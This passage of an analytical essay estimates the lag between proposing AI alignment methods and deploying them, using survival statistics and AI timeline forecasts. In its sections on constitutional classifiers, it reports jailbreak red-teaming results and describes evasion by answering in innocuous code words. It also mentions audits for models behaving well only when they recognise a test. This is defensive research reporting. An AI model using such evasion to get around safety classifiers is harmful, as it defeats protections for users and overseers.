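The method made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop the researchers called an alignment tax. They removed much of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training.

Critics accept most of this but object that the AI business benefited most. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the RLHF papers differ little from the work of "a prescient capabilities-maximizer". By this account, ChatGPT took its code largely from WebGPT, a project to let GPT models browse the internet, and borrowed techniques from InstructGPT. Alignment-minded researchers had worked on both projects. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. A commenter on Christiano's history guessed that the launch led to about $10 billion of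 extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to RLHF.

Christiano doesn't think RLHF mattered that much to business. He says imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues alone. He thinks things changed because ordinary people could easily talk to a model and discovered how good these models had become. His wild guess is that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

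The essay answers that the small InstructGPT model beat the 175-billion-parameter one, and that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. The claim about fine-tuning seems to be a misreading, because Ouyang and colleagues say that the small model beat GPT-3 itself. The confusion probably comes from the chart that the essay cites, which scores every model against a supervised version of GPT-3. The comparison with GPT-3 therefore doesn't show how much training on preferences added to training on demonstrations. The essay's other example is stronger. Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, reportedly had no RLHF and often produced unhinged answers, though claims about how Microsoft trained it rest partly on outsiders' guesses.

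If imitation would have served customers nearly as well as RLHF, as Christiano's defence holds, then RLHF improved little on imitation, at least on the measures that raters used. Its value for safety would then lie mostly in the work that followed, and much of his case does rest on that work. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solution, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components.

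RLHF still counts as a payoff, since it made some unwanted behaviour easier to avoid. But the definition of a payoff leaves out any effect on the deadline. In the later discussion, Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and his critic guessed eight to sixteen. With a mean lag of three years and a mean time left of five years, cutting the time left by even sixteen weeks lowers a single idea's chance only from 62.5 to 61 percent. The critic was more worried about the number of companies that joined the race, which the model doesn't include.

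### Ideas that took months

Later ideas mostly reached products much faster. Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022 and released Claude in March 2023. The link between the two is partly inferred. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of documents that five companies published about their models, treats the constitutional AI paper as a main source on the first Claude because Anthropic released no other documentation for it. The survey's release dates aren't always reliable (it puts GPT-4 in November 2023, eight months late). But Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) confirms that the company has used constitutional AI to align Claude.

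Much of what Constitutional AI needed already existed, because it kept most of the RLHF procedure. A model still learns from comparisons between answers, but another model makes many of those comparisons, guided by written principles, which reduces human labour. Deliberative alignment also reduces human labour, because a model generates the examples of reasoning that people would otherwise write. OpenAI already had models trained this way when it published the method, so the lag from publication to release is zero or negative, as with the methods of Kutasov and colleagues.

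The steps between proposal and release are easier to follow for constitutional classifiers. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote down which content to allow and which to block, had Claude generate many examples of both, and trained separate classifiers on them. In a two-month test of a prototype, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a single jailbreak that would work on ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical.

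The version that Anthropic described in February 2025 needed less compute. It increased the compute required to run the model by 23.7 percent and reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent. However, one participant in a public demonstration that month found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 on May 22, less than four months after the paper on the classifiers (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as the first model released under the company's stricter standard. The safeguards included "real-time classifier guards" that block dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them, but its policy required stronger protection once a model crossed certain thresholds,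 so the company had a reason to have the classifiers ready. RLHF's developers had no such rule to create demand for their method and had to wait for people to become interested.

### What the second version of the classifiers saved

The successor to the first classifiers shows the clearest measured drop in safety overhead among the six ideas. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built it in steps and measured how much compute each step used relative to the previous system.

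| System | Compute (previous system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first step was a classifier that sees the question and answer together, which made the system safer but more expensive. The previous system checked them separately, so an attacker could have the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question.

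The researchers then added a first classifier that used little compute and passed about 10 percent of traffic to a better one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. For a typical open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5 percent of traffic to the separate classifier.

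Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports added compute of roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7 percent. The two sets of figures are consistent, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. Only part of the saving came from new ideas about classifiers. The second step cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but replacing the better classifier with a newer, more efficient one would have cut it by a factor of 3 on its own.

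The saving lowers the overhead of safety only if the new system protects at least as well as the previous one. It probably does, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single case in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the previous system, testers would find 3.7 cases on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. On the other hand, no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions for the final system, while four such jailbreaks worked on the previous system.

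The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from the 0.38 percent published for the first version to 0.05 percent. Compared with the previous system in the table, which refused 0.073 percent of real traffic, the drop is about a third.

It is also unclear when the successor first protected a released model. Its December 2025 test on real traffic was a shadow deployment, in which the system judged live conversations without intervening in them. It is also hard to say when the idea was first proposed. Linear probes date back to 2016, and Anthropic had already described in 2025 a way to detect dangerous inputs that added only one layer's worth of compute to the main model. The lag is around ten years if the probe counts as the idea, but months at most if the whole system does.

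### Sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting

Sparse autoencoders took an intermediate amount of time to reach released models. In an informal report at the end of 2022, researchers proposed using them to interpret language models, and larger experiments followed in 2023. By 2025, Anthropic was using signals from sparse autoencoders to examine Claude models before releasing them, for instance to study whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Their use in these audits is better documented than their benefit, because an audit can reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss without showing how much work it would have taken to find the problem another way.

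Inoculation prompting came into use within weeks of publication. Two groups published papers on it in October 2025, and in November Anthropic reported using it in training Claude. The method took little engineering to adopt, because a developer only has to add a sentence or two to the training prompts. It should also be cheap, though its effect on the total cost of making a model safe is unknown.

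### When the inventor is also the deployer

In most of the fast cases, the same company invented the method and released the model. Anthropic did both for constitutional AI and constitutional classifiers, and OpenAI did both for deliberative alignment. Work goes faster inside one company because the researchers know its models and can talk to the people who train them. The company can also keep an idea private until it is nearly ready, which shortens the measured lag because part of the development happens before publication. Only the faster work would help an idea arrive before transformative AI.

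RLHF is a mixed case. Christiano published the idea before he joined OpenAI full-time, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain wrote the 2017 paper. Researchers then carried the idea between companies as they changed jobs. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over OpenAI's alignment team in 2021 and is a co-author of the 2026 classifier paper at Anthropic. If the idea had stayed on a blog and no one at a leading company had wanted to work on it, it might have taken much longer to reach released models.

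A lab can adopt an outside idea within months. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace a recent method for combining several specialist models into one. Xiaomi introduced it in January 2026 with its MiMo Flash v2 model, and DeepSeek was using it by April and Nvidia by June. But this method makes models more capable, so rivals had an obvious reason to copy it. An alignment idea that only makes a model safer may spread more slowly, especially if it adds to running costs.

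RLHF is also a large part of why recent ideas reached released models so quickly. Developers already had models that could follow written principles, judge answers and generate training data, none of which was possible in 2015. An idea that fits into existing training, as constitutional AI did, can now reach a product in months, while one that needs a different kind of training or more capable models could still take years.

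### Ideas still pending

Several well-known proposals have been around for years without a documented benefit. Most address a weakness of RLHF, which is that people can't reliably judge answers to questions they don't understand.

| Pending idea | Early public account | Time pending by October 2026 | Closest thing in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | January 2017 or earlier | Nearly 10 years or more | AI feedback, as in constitutional AI |
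| Debate | 2018 | About 8 years | None documented |
| Recursive reward modelling | November 2018 | Nearly 8 years | AI critics that help human raters |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | December 2021 | Nearly 5 years | Probes that detect harmful content |

In iterated amplification, a human expert trains a weak AI agent, then works with it, taking more time, to make better decisions than either could alone. The next agent learns from those decisions. Repeating this should produce increasingly capable agents that still do what the expert wants. Christiano (2017) presented an early form in slides from January 2017, which also listed unsolved problems. One is ensuring that the human, with the agent's help and extra time, outperforms the agent they are training. A summary published by MIRI (2018), an alignment research institute, shows that people discussed the approach under two names, "ALBA" and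 "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", so its start date is as debatable as that of RLHF.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can recognize a flaw more easily when someone points it out than find it alone. Irving already had debate in mind when he joined OpenAI in 2017, and saw RLHF as the first step towards it. Researchers have since tested debate in experiments, but no company appears to have documented using it to train a leading model that was released.

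Recursive reward modelling has only partly reached released models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out a plan to learn what a user wants from their feedback and then train an agent to achieve it. InstructGPT was trained this way. The recursive part, meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided, breaks the judging into easier pieces and trains other AI systems to help with them. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code for human raters, and said it was starting to build such models into its rating process. This is the simplest form of the recursive idea, but the announcement doesn't show that it has paid off.

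Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get a model to report what it knows, even when no person can check the report. The probes in the new classifiers also read a model's internal activity, but Cunningham and colleagues trained them on examples labelled as harmful or harmless, and people can check those labels. The probes don't address the hard part of the problem, which is what to do when there are no labels anyone can trust.

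Some of these ideas may have had to wait for better models, as RLHF did. Christiano has said that he expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Others may never work. *What just happened?* endorses Yudkowsky's objection to iterated amplification, that the hard part of alignment reappears in the interactions between the many agents. If he is right, amplification doesn't count towards λ.

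All four have already been pending longer than any of the five faster ideas took to reach a released model, so averaging only the finished cases would make the lag look too short.

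## Estimating the lag when unfinished ideas are missing from the record

The six alignment ideas that have reached released models took an average of 1.7 years to do so, though human feedback took about seven. This average underestimates the mean lag m because slow ideas from recent years have not had time to reach them.

### Why the successes look fast

An idea usually enters the record when a company uses it and somebody then looks up when it was first proposed. If it was proposed four years ago, the recorded lag between proposal and use must be under four years. Statisticians call this right truncation. If lags are exponentially distributed with a true mean of five years, 55 percent of the useful ideas proposed four years ago have paid off by now, and their average lag is only 1.7 years.

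The table gives the same calculation for other ages, always with a true mean of five years.

| Years since the ideas were proposed | Share that has paid off | Average lag of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.5 years |
| 2 | 33% | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 55% | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 98% | 4.6 years |

The lags hadn't changed, but someone who looked only at the successes would think they had shrunk from nearly five years to six months.

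Epidemiologists met this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) examines 304 people in the UK who had died by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March was in the data only if they died within five days, while someone who fell ill on 20 March could have died two weeks later and still been counted. The average time from symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. Correcting for truncation gave estimates of 19 to 36 days with one family of curves, depending on the method.

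*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* points out that the bias is worse when new cases are increasing, because a larger share of cases is recent. The same would be true of a growing research field. If the true mean lag were five years and ideas had been proposed at a steady rate for ten years, the successes so far would have an average lag of 2.4 years. If proposals had instead grown continuously at 20 percent a year, the average would be 2.0 years.

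The five alignment successes proposed since December 2022 have an average lag of 0.7 years. If the true mean were seven years, truncation alone would reduce the expected average for ideas of their ages to 1.1 years. Most of the contrast with human feedback could therefore appear even if the underlying lag hadn't changed. But four of the five took less than four months, which truncation doesn't explain well, so some of the speed-up is probably real.

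### Correcting for the time available

Much of the standard correction comes from research on AIDS in the 1980s. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, studied people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many there were. Doctors found them only when they developed AIDS, and then traced the infection back to a transfusion. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, treated the general case, in which researchers find a person only when the second of two events happens, and then date the first.

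The correction works through the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded lags under a given value of m. The best estimate is the m that makes it largest. Write f(t) for the probability density of a lag of t years and, as before, G(t) for the chance that a lag is no longer than t. The naive likelihood multiplies together the f(t) of all the successes. The corrected one also takes into account the window w, the time from each idea's proposal to the day of the count:

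likelihood = product over all successes of f(t) / G(w)

Dividing by G(w) gives the likelihood of a lag of t years among lags short enough to be on record. If lags are exponential with mean m, each factor is (1/m)e^(−t/m) / (1 − e^(−w/m)).

Lagakos and colleagues did this without assuming a particular curve, by running time backwards. For a lag of three years, for example, they take the successes whose proposals are at least three years old and whose lags were three years or less. The share of these that took exactly three years is a fair estimate, because a three-year lag would have been visible in all of them. Repeating this for each length, from the longest down, gives the whole distribution. Kalbfleisch and Lawless extended the approach to test whether lags depend on other characteristics, such as a patient's age.

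The main advantage of conditioning on the window is that it needs no list of unfinished cases, but the data then contain nothing about lags longer than the longest window. Seaman and colleagues show that the share of such lags could be anything from almost none to almost all, unless the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of lags. In their COVID data, the estimated share of patients who survived longer than 30 days ranged from 21 to 88 percent, and some distributions that looked much alike within the observed range differed widely beyond it.

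Small samples make this worse. If six successes have an average lag of three years and all have the same window, the corrected mean is 3.7 years for a ten-year window, 5.1 for an eight-year window and 8.1 for a seven-year window. A six-year window gives no finite estimate. The average lag would then be exactly half the window, as expected if all lags up to six years were equally common, and an exponential curve approaches that pattern only as its mean grows without limit.

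### Including the pending ideas

Alignment researchers have an advantage over the AIDS researchers, because unfinished ideas are public and somebody can list them. An idea that has been pending for eight years is an incomplete observation. Its lag is unknown but longer than eight years, so it contributes the probability of that:

likelihood = product over successes of f(t) × product over pending ideas of [1 − G(w)]

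With an exponential lag and d successes, this becomes (1/m)^d × e^(−S/m), where S is the total time that all the ideas, finished and pending, have spent waiting. It is largest at a very simple value:

m = S / d

For example, if six ideas succeeded after a combined 18 years and four others have been pending for a combined 20 years, the successes alone give a mean lag of 3 years. Including the pending time gives 38 years of waiting for six successes, or a mean of 6.3 years.

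Six payoffs give only a rough estimate of the mean lag, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 3 to 17 years. If the mean were 17 years, 38 years of waiting would produce 2.2 payoffs on average, and six or more would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time. If it were 2.9 years, the expected number would be 13, and six or fewer would be equally rare. Adding more pending ideas would shift the interval upwards without making it proportionally narrower, because its relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of payoffs.

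The method is fair only if the list includes ideas regardless of how they turned out. A list of every success but only the best-known pending ideas leaves out the time that other pending ideas have already spent waiting, which makes m too small.

### Slow ideas and dead ones

The opposite error is to include ideas that will never pay off, since λ and m describe only ideas that eventually would. In the illustrative case, the mean lag is 6.3 years if all four pending ideas will eventually pay off and 3 years if none will. If the ideas that never will account for half of the 20 years of waiting, the mean is 4.7 years.

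Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with patients who haven't relapsed. Some are cured and others will relapse later. Yuen and Musta (2026) note in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* that nobody can tell the two groups apart while both are still under observation. The usual clue is a plateau, where the share of patients without a relapse stops falling. If the study has gone on long enough, the height of the plateau estimates the share who are cured. Yuen and Musta propose treating a study as long enough when an uncured patient's chance of relapsing later is below a small threshold, such as 1 percent.

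By that standard, alignment research is far too young. If lags are exponential with a mean of seven years, it takes 32 years for the share of useful ideas still pending to fall below 1 percent. Even with a mean of three years, it takes 14 years, and the oldest of the well-known pending ideas was proposed about ten years ago.

A plateau can also be false. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 cases in which everyone eventually has the event but the risk rises and falls in waves. When they ended observation during the first lull, a standard model put the share who would never have the event at around 55 percent. When they ended it during the next lull, the estimate was 25 percent. The true share was zero, yet the data passed the formal tests for a real plateau both times. Putter and Andersen admit that the example looks contrived, but it may be realistic for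 alignment ideas, since several could be waiting for the same improvement in AI models and then pay off close together.

How much a long wait counts against an idea depends on m, the average time useful ideas take to pay off. Iterated amplification has gone about 9.8 years without paying off. Suppose it had an even chance of ever doing so when Christiano first proposed it. If m is seven years, that chance is now about 20 percent, and if m is three years, it is about 4 percent. But estimating m requires deciding whether to count amplification among the useful ideas.

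Whether the pending ideas are assumed to pay off affects the final answer less than one might expect, provided the same assumption is used for λ, the yearly rate of new ideas that eventually pay off, and m, their mean lag. For illustration, suppose researchers proposed only these ten alignment ideas, six finished and four pending, in the 11.3 years since mid-2015. If all ten will pay off eventually, λ is 0.88 a year and m is 6.8 years, so the expected number of payoffs from new ideas in the next five years is 1.3. If the four pending ideas will never pay off, λ falls to 0.53 but m falls to 1.7 years, and the expected number is 1.8. Combining the higher λ with the shorter lag would give 3.0, but this is inconsistent because it includes the pending ideas in λ and excludes them from m.

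### The lag fitted to past alignment ideas

Applying the second method to the actual record takes several judgment calls. Here the day of the count is the start of October 2026.

- Human feedback gets seven years, from mid-2015 to mid-2022, halfway between the two candidate release dates.
- Deliberative alignment gets a lag of zero, not a negative one.
- All six finished ideas count as payoffs, though three of them have no comparable figure for safety cost.
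- The four best-known pending ideas count as slow, not dead, and their near relatives already in use don't count as payoffs.
- Every idea has the same exponential lag, independent of the others.

| Idea | Status | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Paid off | 7.0 |
| Sparse autoencoders in audits | Paid off | 2.8 |
| Constitutional classifiers | Paid off | 0.3 |
| Constitutional AI | Paid off | 0.25 |
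| Inoculation prompting | Paid off | 0.1 |
| Deliberative alignment | Paid off | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | Pending | 9.8 |
| Debate | Pending | 8.0 |
| Recursive reward modelling | Pending | 7.9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Pending | 4.8 |

The total is 41 years for six payoffs, so the fitted mean lag is 6.8 years, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 19. That is four times the average lag among only the ideas that paid off. If the mean time left were five years, as in the earlier illustration, a single new idea would have a 42 percent chance of paying off in time, compared with 74 percent using that naive average.

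Moving one of the provisional dates by a few months would hardly matter. The decisions about what counts matter a great deal.

| Change to the choices above | Mean lag (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 3.1 to 19 |
| Human feedback dated from June 2017 | 6.5 | 3.0 to 18 |
| Deliberative alignment left out | 8.2 | 3.5 to 25 |
| Recursive reward modelling counted as paid off in 2024 | 5.5 | 2.7 to 14 |
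| Iterated amplification treated as dead | 5.2 | 2.4 to 14 |
| All four pending ideas treated as dead | 1.7 | 0.8 to 4.7 |
| Ten more ideas added, each pending for three years | 12 | 5.4 to 32 |
| The three finished ideas without cost figures treated as pending | 15 | 5.1 to 72 |

The last row applies the definition of a payoff most strictly, but it probably overstates the lag, because companies seldom publish cost comparisons even when a method has made their work easier. The row with ten extra ideas matters because researchers have published many more alignment proposals than the four listed, though most will presumably never pay off.

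We can instead ignore the pending ideas and estimate the lag from the finished ones alone, allowing for the fact that each had to pay off within the time available to be counted. This gives a mean lag of about 11 years, with a 95 percent interval that starts at 1.4 years and has no upper limit. The estimate is high because two of the finished ideas, human feedback and sparse autoencoders, each took well over half of the time available. Under both methods, the naive average is probably too low, but the finished ideas alone can't rule it out.

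The intervals are also too narrow. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling may all need more capable models before they pay off, so their lags are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

A more serious problem is that the exponential curve fits badly. With a mean of 6.8 years, only about 5 percent of lags should be under four months, but four of the ten ideas paid off that quickly. The first public proposal of each of those four came with a working demonstration. The other six (human feedback, sparse autoencoders and the four pending ideas) began as proposals that somebody still had to make work. Together they have 40 years of waiting and two payoffs, which gives a mean lag of 20 years and an interval from about 6 to well over 100 years.

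The ten ideas may therefore belong to two groups, one with lags of a couple of months and one with lags of many years. If 40 percent of useful ideas were in the quick group and the mean time left were two years, a single idea would have a 42 percent chance of paying off in time, compared with 23 percent under the exponential curve with a mean of 6.8 years. With a mean of five years left, the chances would be closer, at 51 and 42 percent respectively.

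I would not rely on the 40 percent, though, because the list leaves out methods that worked in a published experiment but that companies ignored. There must be many of these, and without them the quick group has the same bias as any other list of successes.

### Lags in medicine and industry

Estimates from older fields are mostly longer. Several medical studies arrived at the same figure of 17 years. Morris and colleagues suspected this was partly because longer lags are hard to trace through citation indexes, other records and people's memories, which would cap the estimates.

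In 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked further back. They took treatments for which at least one study claiming a benefit had more than 1,000 citations, and traced each to the first paper or patent describing it. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes their median lag as 24 years, with the middle half of the cases taking between 14 and 44 years. The median was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or scaled down, and 17 years for the rest. So the longest lags were mostly for old substances, such as vitamin E, about which somebody had made an exaggerated new claim. These cases would not count as payoffs under a definition that requires evidence of a benefit.

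Studies that trace famous treatments back to their origins leave out the ideas that failed. An earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), instead started with 101 papers from 1979 to 1983 that promised a new therapy or means of prevention, and checked what had become of them by October 2002. Researchers had published a randomised trial for 27 of them, and 19 of those had a trial with favourable results. Five of the 101 papers had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was in extensive use.

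Treating the other 96 as merely slow would put the mean lag above 400 years, which is absurd, so most of them must be ideas that will never pay off. The follow-up was long enough to support this, because an idea with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. No one yet knows the equivalent point for alignment ideas, but if it were similar, iterated amplification would be close to it.

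Industrial lags are closer to the fitted figure. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked research executives at 76 large American firms about products and processes introduced between 1975 and 1985 that had depended on recent academic work. The average time from the academic finding to the first commercial use was 7.0 years, ranging from 4.2 in instruments to 9.8 in metals. The average in information processing, the industry nearest to AI, was also 7.0. Mansfield measured from the last finding each product needed, so the lags from earlier findings were longer.

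Mansfield left out academic work more than 15 years old, which also truncates his data. If lags were exponential, an average of 7.0 years under that cutoff would imply a true mean of about 37 years. But he cites an earlier study by Gellman that allowed longer lags and still found an average of 7.2 years. The two averages are easier to reconcile if industrial lags cluster around several years, with few very short or very long. The curve for alignment seems to have the opposite shape, so the similarity between 7.0 and 6.8 years is probably a coincidence.

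A follow-up covering 1986 to 1994, summarised in AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*, found that the lag had become significantly shorter. It used the same 15-year cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain the change. Growth in academic research might explain it, because when a larger share of research is recent, a new product is more likely to be based on recent research.

Ideas spread among researchers faster than they reach products. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used citations to scientific papers and found that the most common lag was about three years, both between universities and between firms and universities. A citation shows only that somebody has come across an idea, so three years is closer to a lower limit on the lag until use than to an estimate of it.

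There are good reasons to expect alignment ideas to reach use faster than medical ones. One study that Morris and colleagues reviewed put the time from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval for American drugs at 7.5 years, and alignment methods need no such approval. A developer can often test a training method in days or weeks and release the result with its next model. Most of the quick alignment ideas also benefited from a close link between inventor and user, which helps in medicine too. When an author of one of the 101 promising papers worked in industry, clinical testing came about eight times faster (with an uncertainty range of three to nineteen times).

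Urgency might also shorten the lag. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines what it would take to get a vaccine in 17 months instead of the usual 17 years, and notes that an extreme crisis makes extraordinary things possible. But governments and patients badly wanted a vaccine, while a method that only makes a model safer has fewer eager customers. The vaccine's makers could also measure whether it prevented disease. A convincing trial is much harder to run for methods meant to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, because those systems may not exist yet.

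## How much time AI forecasts leave

Some AI forecasts leave less time than the 6.8-year mean lag fitted to past alignment ideas, and others leave more. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI systems to take over AI research within about a year. That spring, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had forecast general AI for 2050. Part of this gap is real disagreement, and part is because the two groups were forecasting different events under different conditions.

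### The current forecasts

The shortest timelines among the detailed forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. It forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All the forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

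Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. It is now 2027, according to a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The median shifted mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In the August model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs.

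Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, puts SAR in July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated puts it in late 2027.
- Extending employees' own reports of how much more work they do with AI puts it in mid-2028.
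- Running the full August model again, and keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate, puts it in February 2027.

These dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods use data from one company, and several depend on the same estimate by METR. The last method also relies on the August model in the same range where that model had been wrong. The forecasters wrote the update in a hurry and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

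In a longer-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asks when a single system will pass several hard tests. A copy of the question, with the same title, on the prediction market Manifold lists the tests. They include a two-hour conversation, with images and audio allowed, in which human judges try to identify the machine, and assembling a complicated model car, given a suitable robot body. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032. For "weakly general" AI, which has to pass easier tests, it was August 2028.

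In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

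AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project suspects that most of these experts have thought little about forecasting general AI.

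Averaging these dates would not give a better forecast, because they refer to different milestones. Someone could consistently expect SAR in 2027, a system that passes the Metaculus tests in 2032 and agreement among the panel's experts in 2050. The average of the first and last dates is about 2038, when this person expects none of the three. The forecasts also depend on different assumptions. In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, while forecasters on Metaculus presumably allow for regulation, pauses and wars.

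### Turning a median into a distribution

The model needs a probability for every possible deadline, but most forecasters publish only one or two numbers. If the deadline is exponential, one number is enough. A probability p of arrival within t years gives

M = t / (−ln(1 − p))

For a median, p is one half, so M is the median time left divided by 0.69. In July 2026, the Metaculus median for a general AI system was 6.2 years away, which gives an M of 9.0 years. The TED-AI forecast came out 1.14 years before the end of 2027. A 35 percent chance of TED-AI by then gives an M of 2.6 years, a 50 percent chance gives 1.6 years, and a 65 percent chance gives 1.1 years.

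The median expert on the panel gives general AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050. That makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 40 percent, which implies an M of about 47 years. The 80 percent chance by 2100 implies an M of about 46 years, so a single exponential curve fits both answers. Treating 2050 as an unconditional median would have given an M of only 35 years.

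| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | M in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Under 1.6 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None | 3.0 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI system | October 2032 | None | 9.0 |
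| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in non-physical work | 2050 | Arrives before 2100 | About 47 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science | About 34 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | AI able to automate every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science | About 134 |

Each M counts from the date of the forecast.

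Quartiles can be used to check whether the exponential shape is reasonable. In October 2025, forecasters on Anthony's question gave a 25 percent chance by October 2028, 50 percent by June 2033 and 75 percent by June 2045. Those dates were 3.0, 7.6 and 19.6 years away. An exponential curve with the same median has quartiles at 3.2 and 15.2 years, so it fits the early half well but makes very late dates too unlikely. Brendan Halstead's August forecast for an Automated Coder has a similar long tail. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead gave it 60 percent by January 2030 but only 80 percent by January 2035, when an exponential curve through the first figure would have reached 90 percent.

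A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fits all three Metaculus dates almost exactly. Its mean is about 20 years, compared with 11 for the exponential curve. With a mean lag of 6.8 years, a single idea has a 63 percent chance of paying off in time under the lognormal curve and 62 percent under the exponential one. The chances are similar because the curves differ mostly in how late the latest deadlines fall, and an idea has usually paid off by then. Putting the lognormal mean into the formula M/(M + m) would wrongly give 75 percent.

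For TED-AI, by contrast, the exponential curve makes very early arrival too likely. With an M of 1.6 years, it gives a 5 percent chance of arrival within the first month, although SAR would presumably have to come first. Splitting the wait into two equal exponential stages with the same overall median cuts that chance to under 1 percent. But it lowers a single idea's chance of paying off only from 19 to 17 percent, so the exponential version is good enough here as well.

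### How earlier forecasts fared

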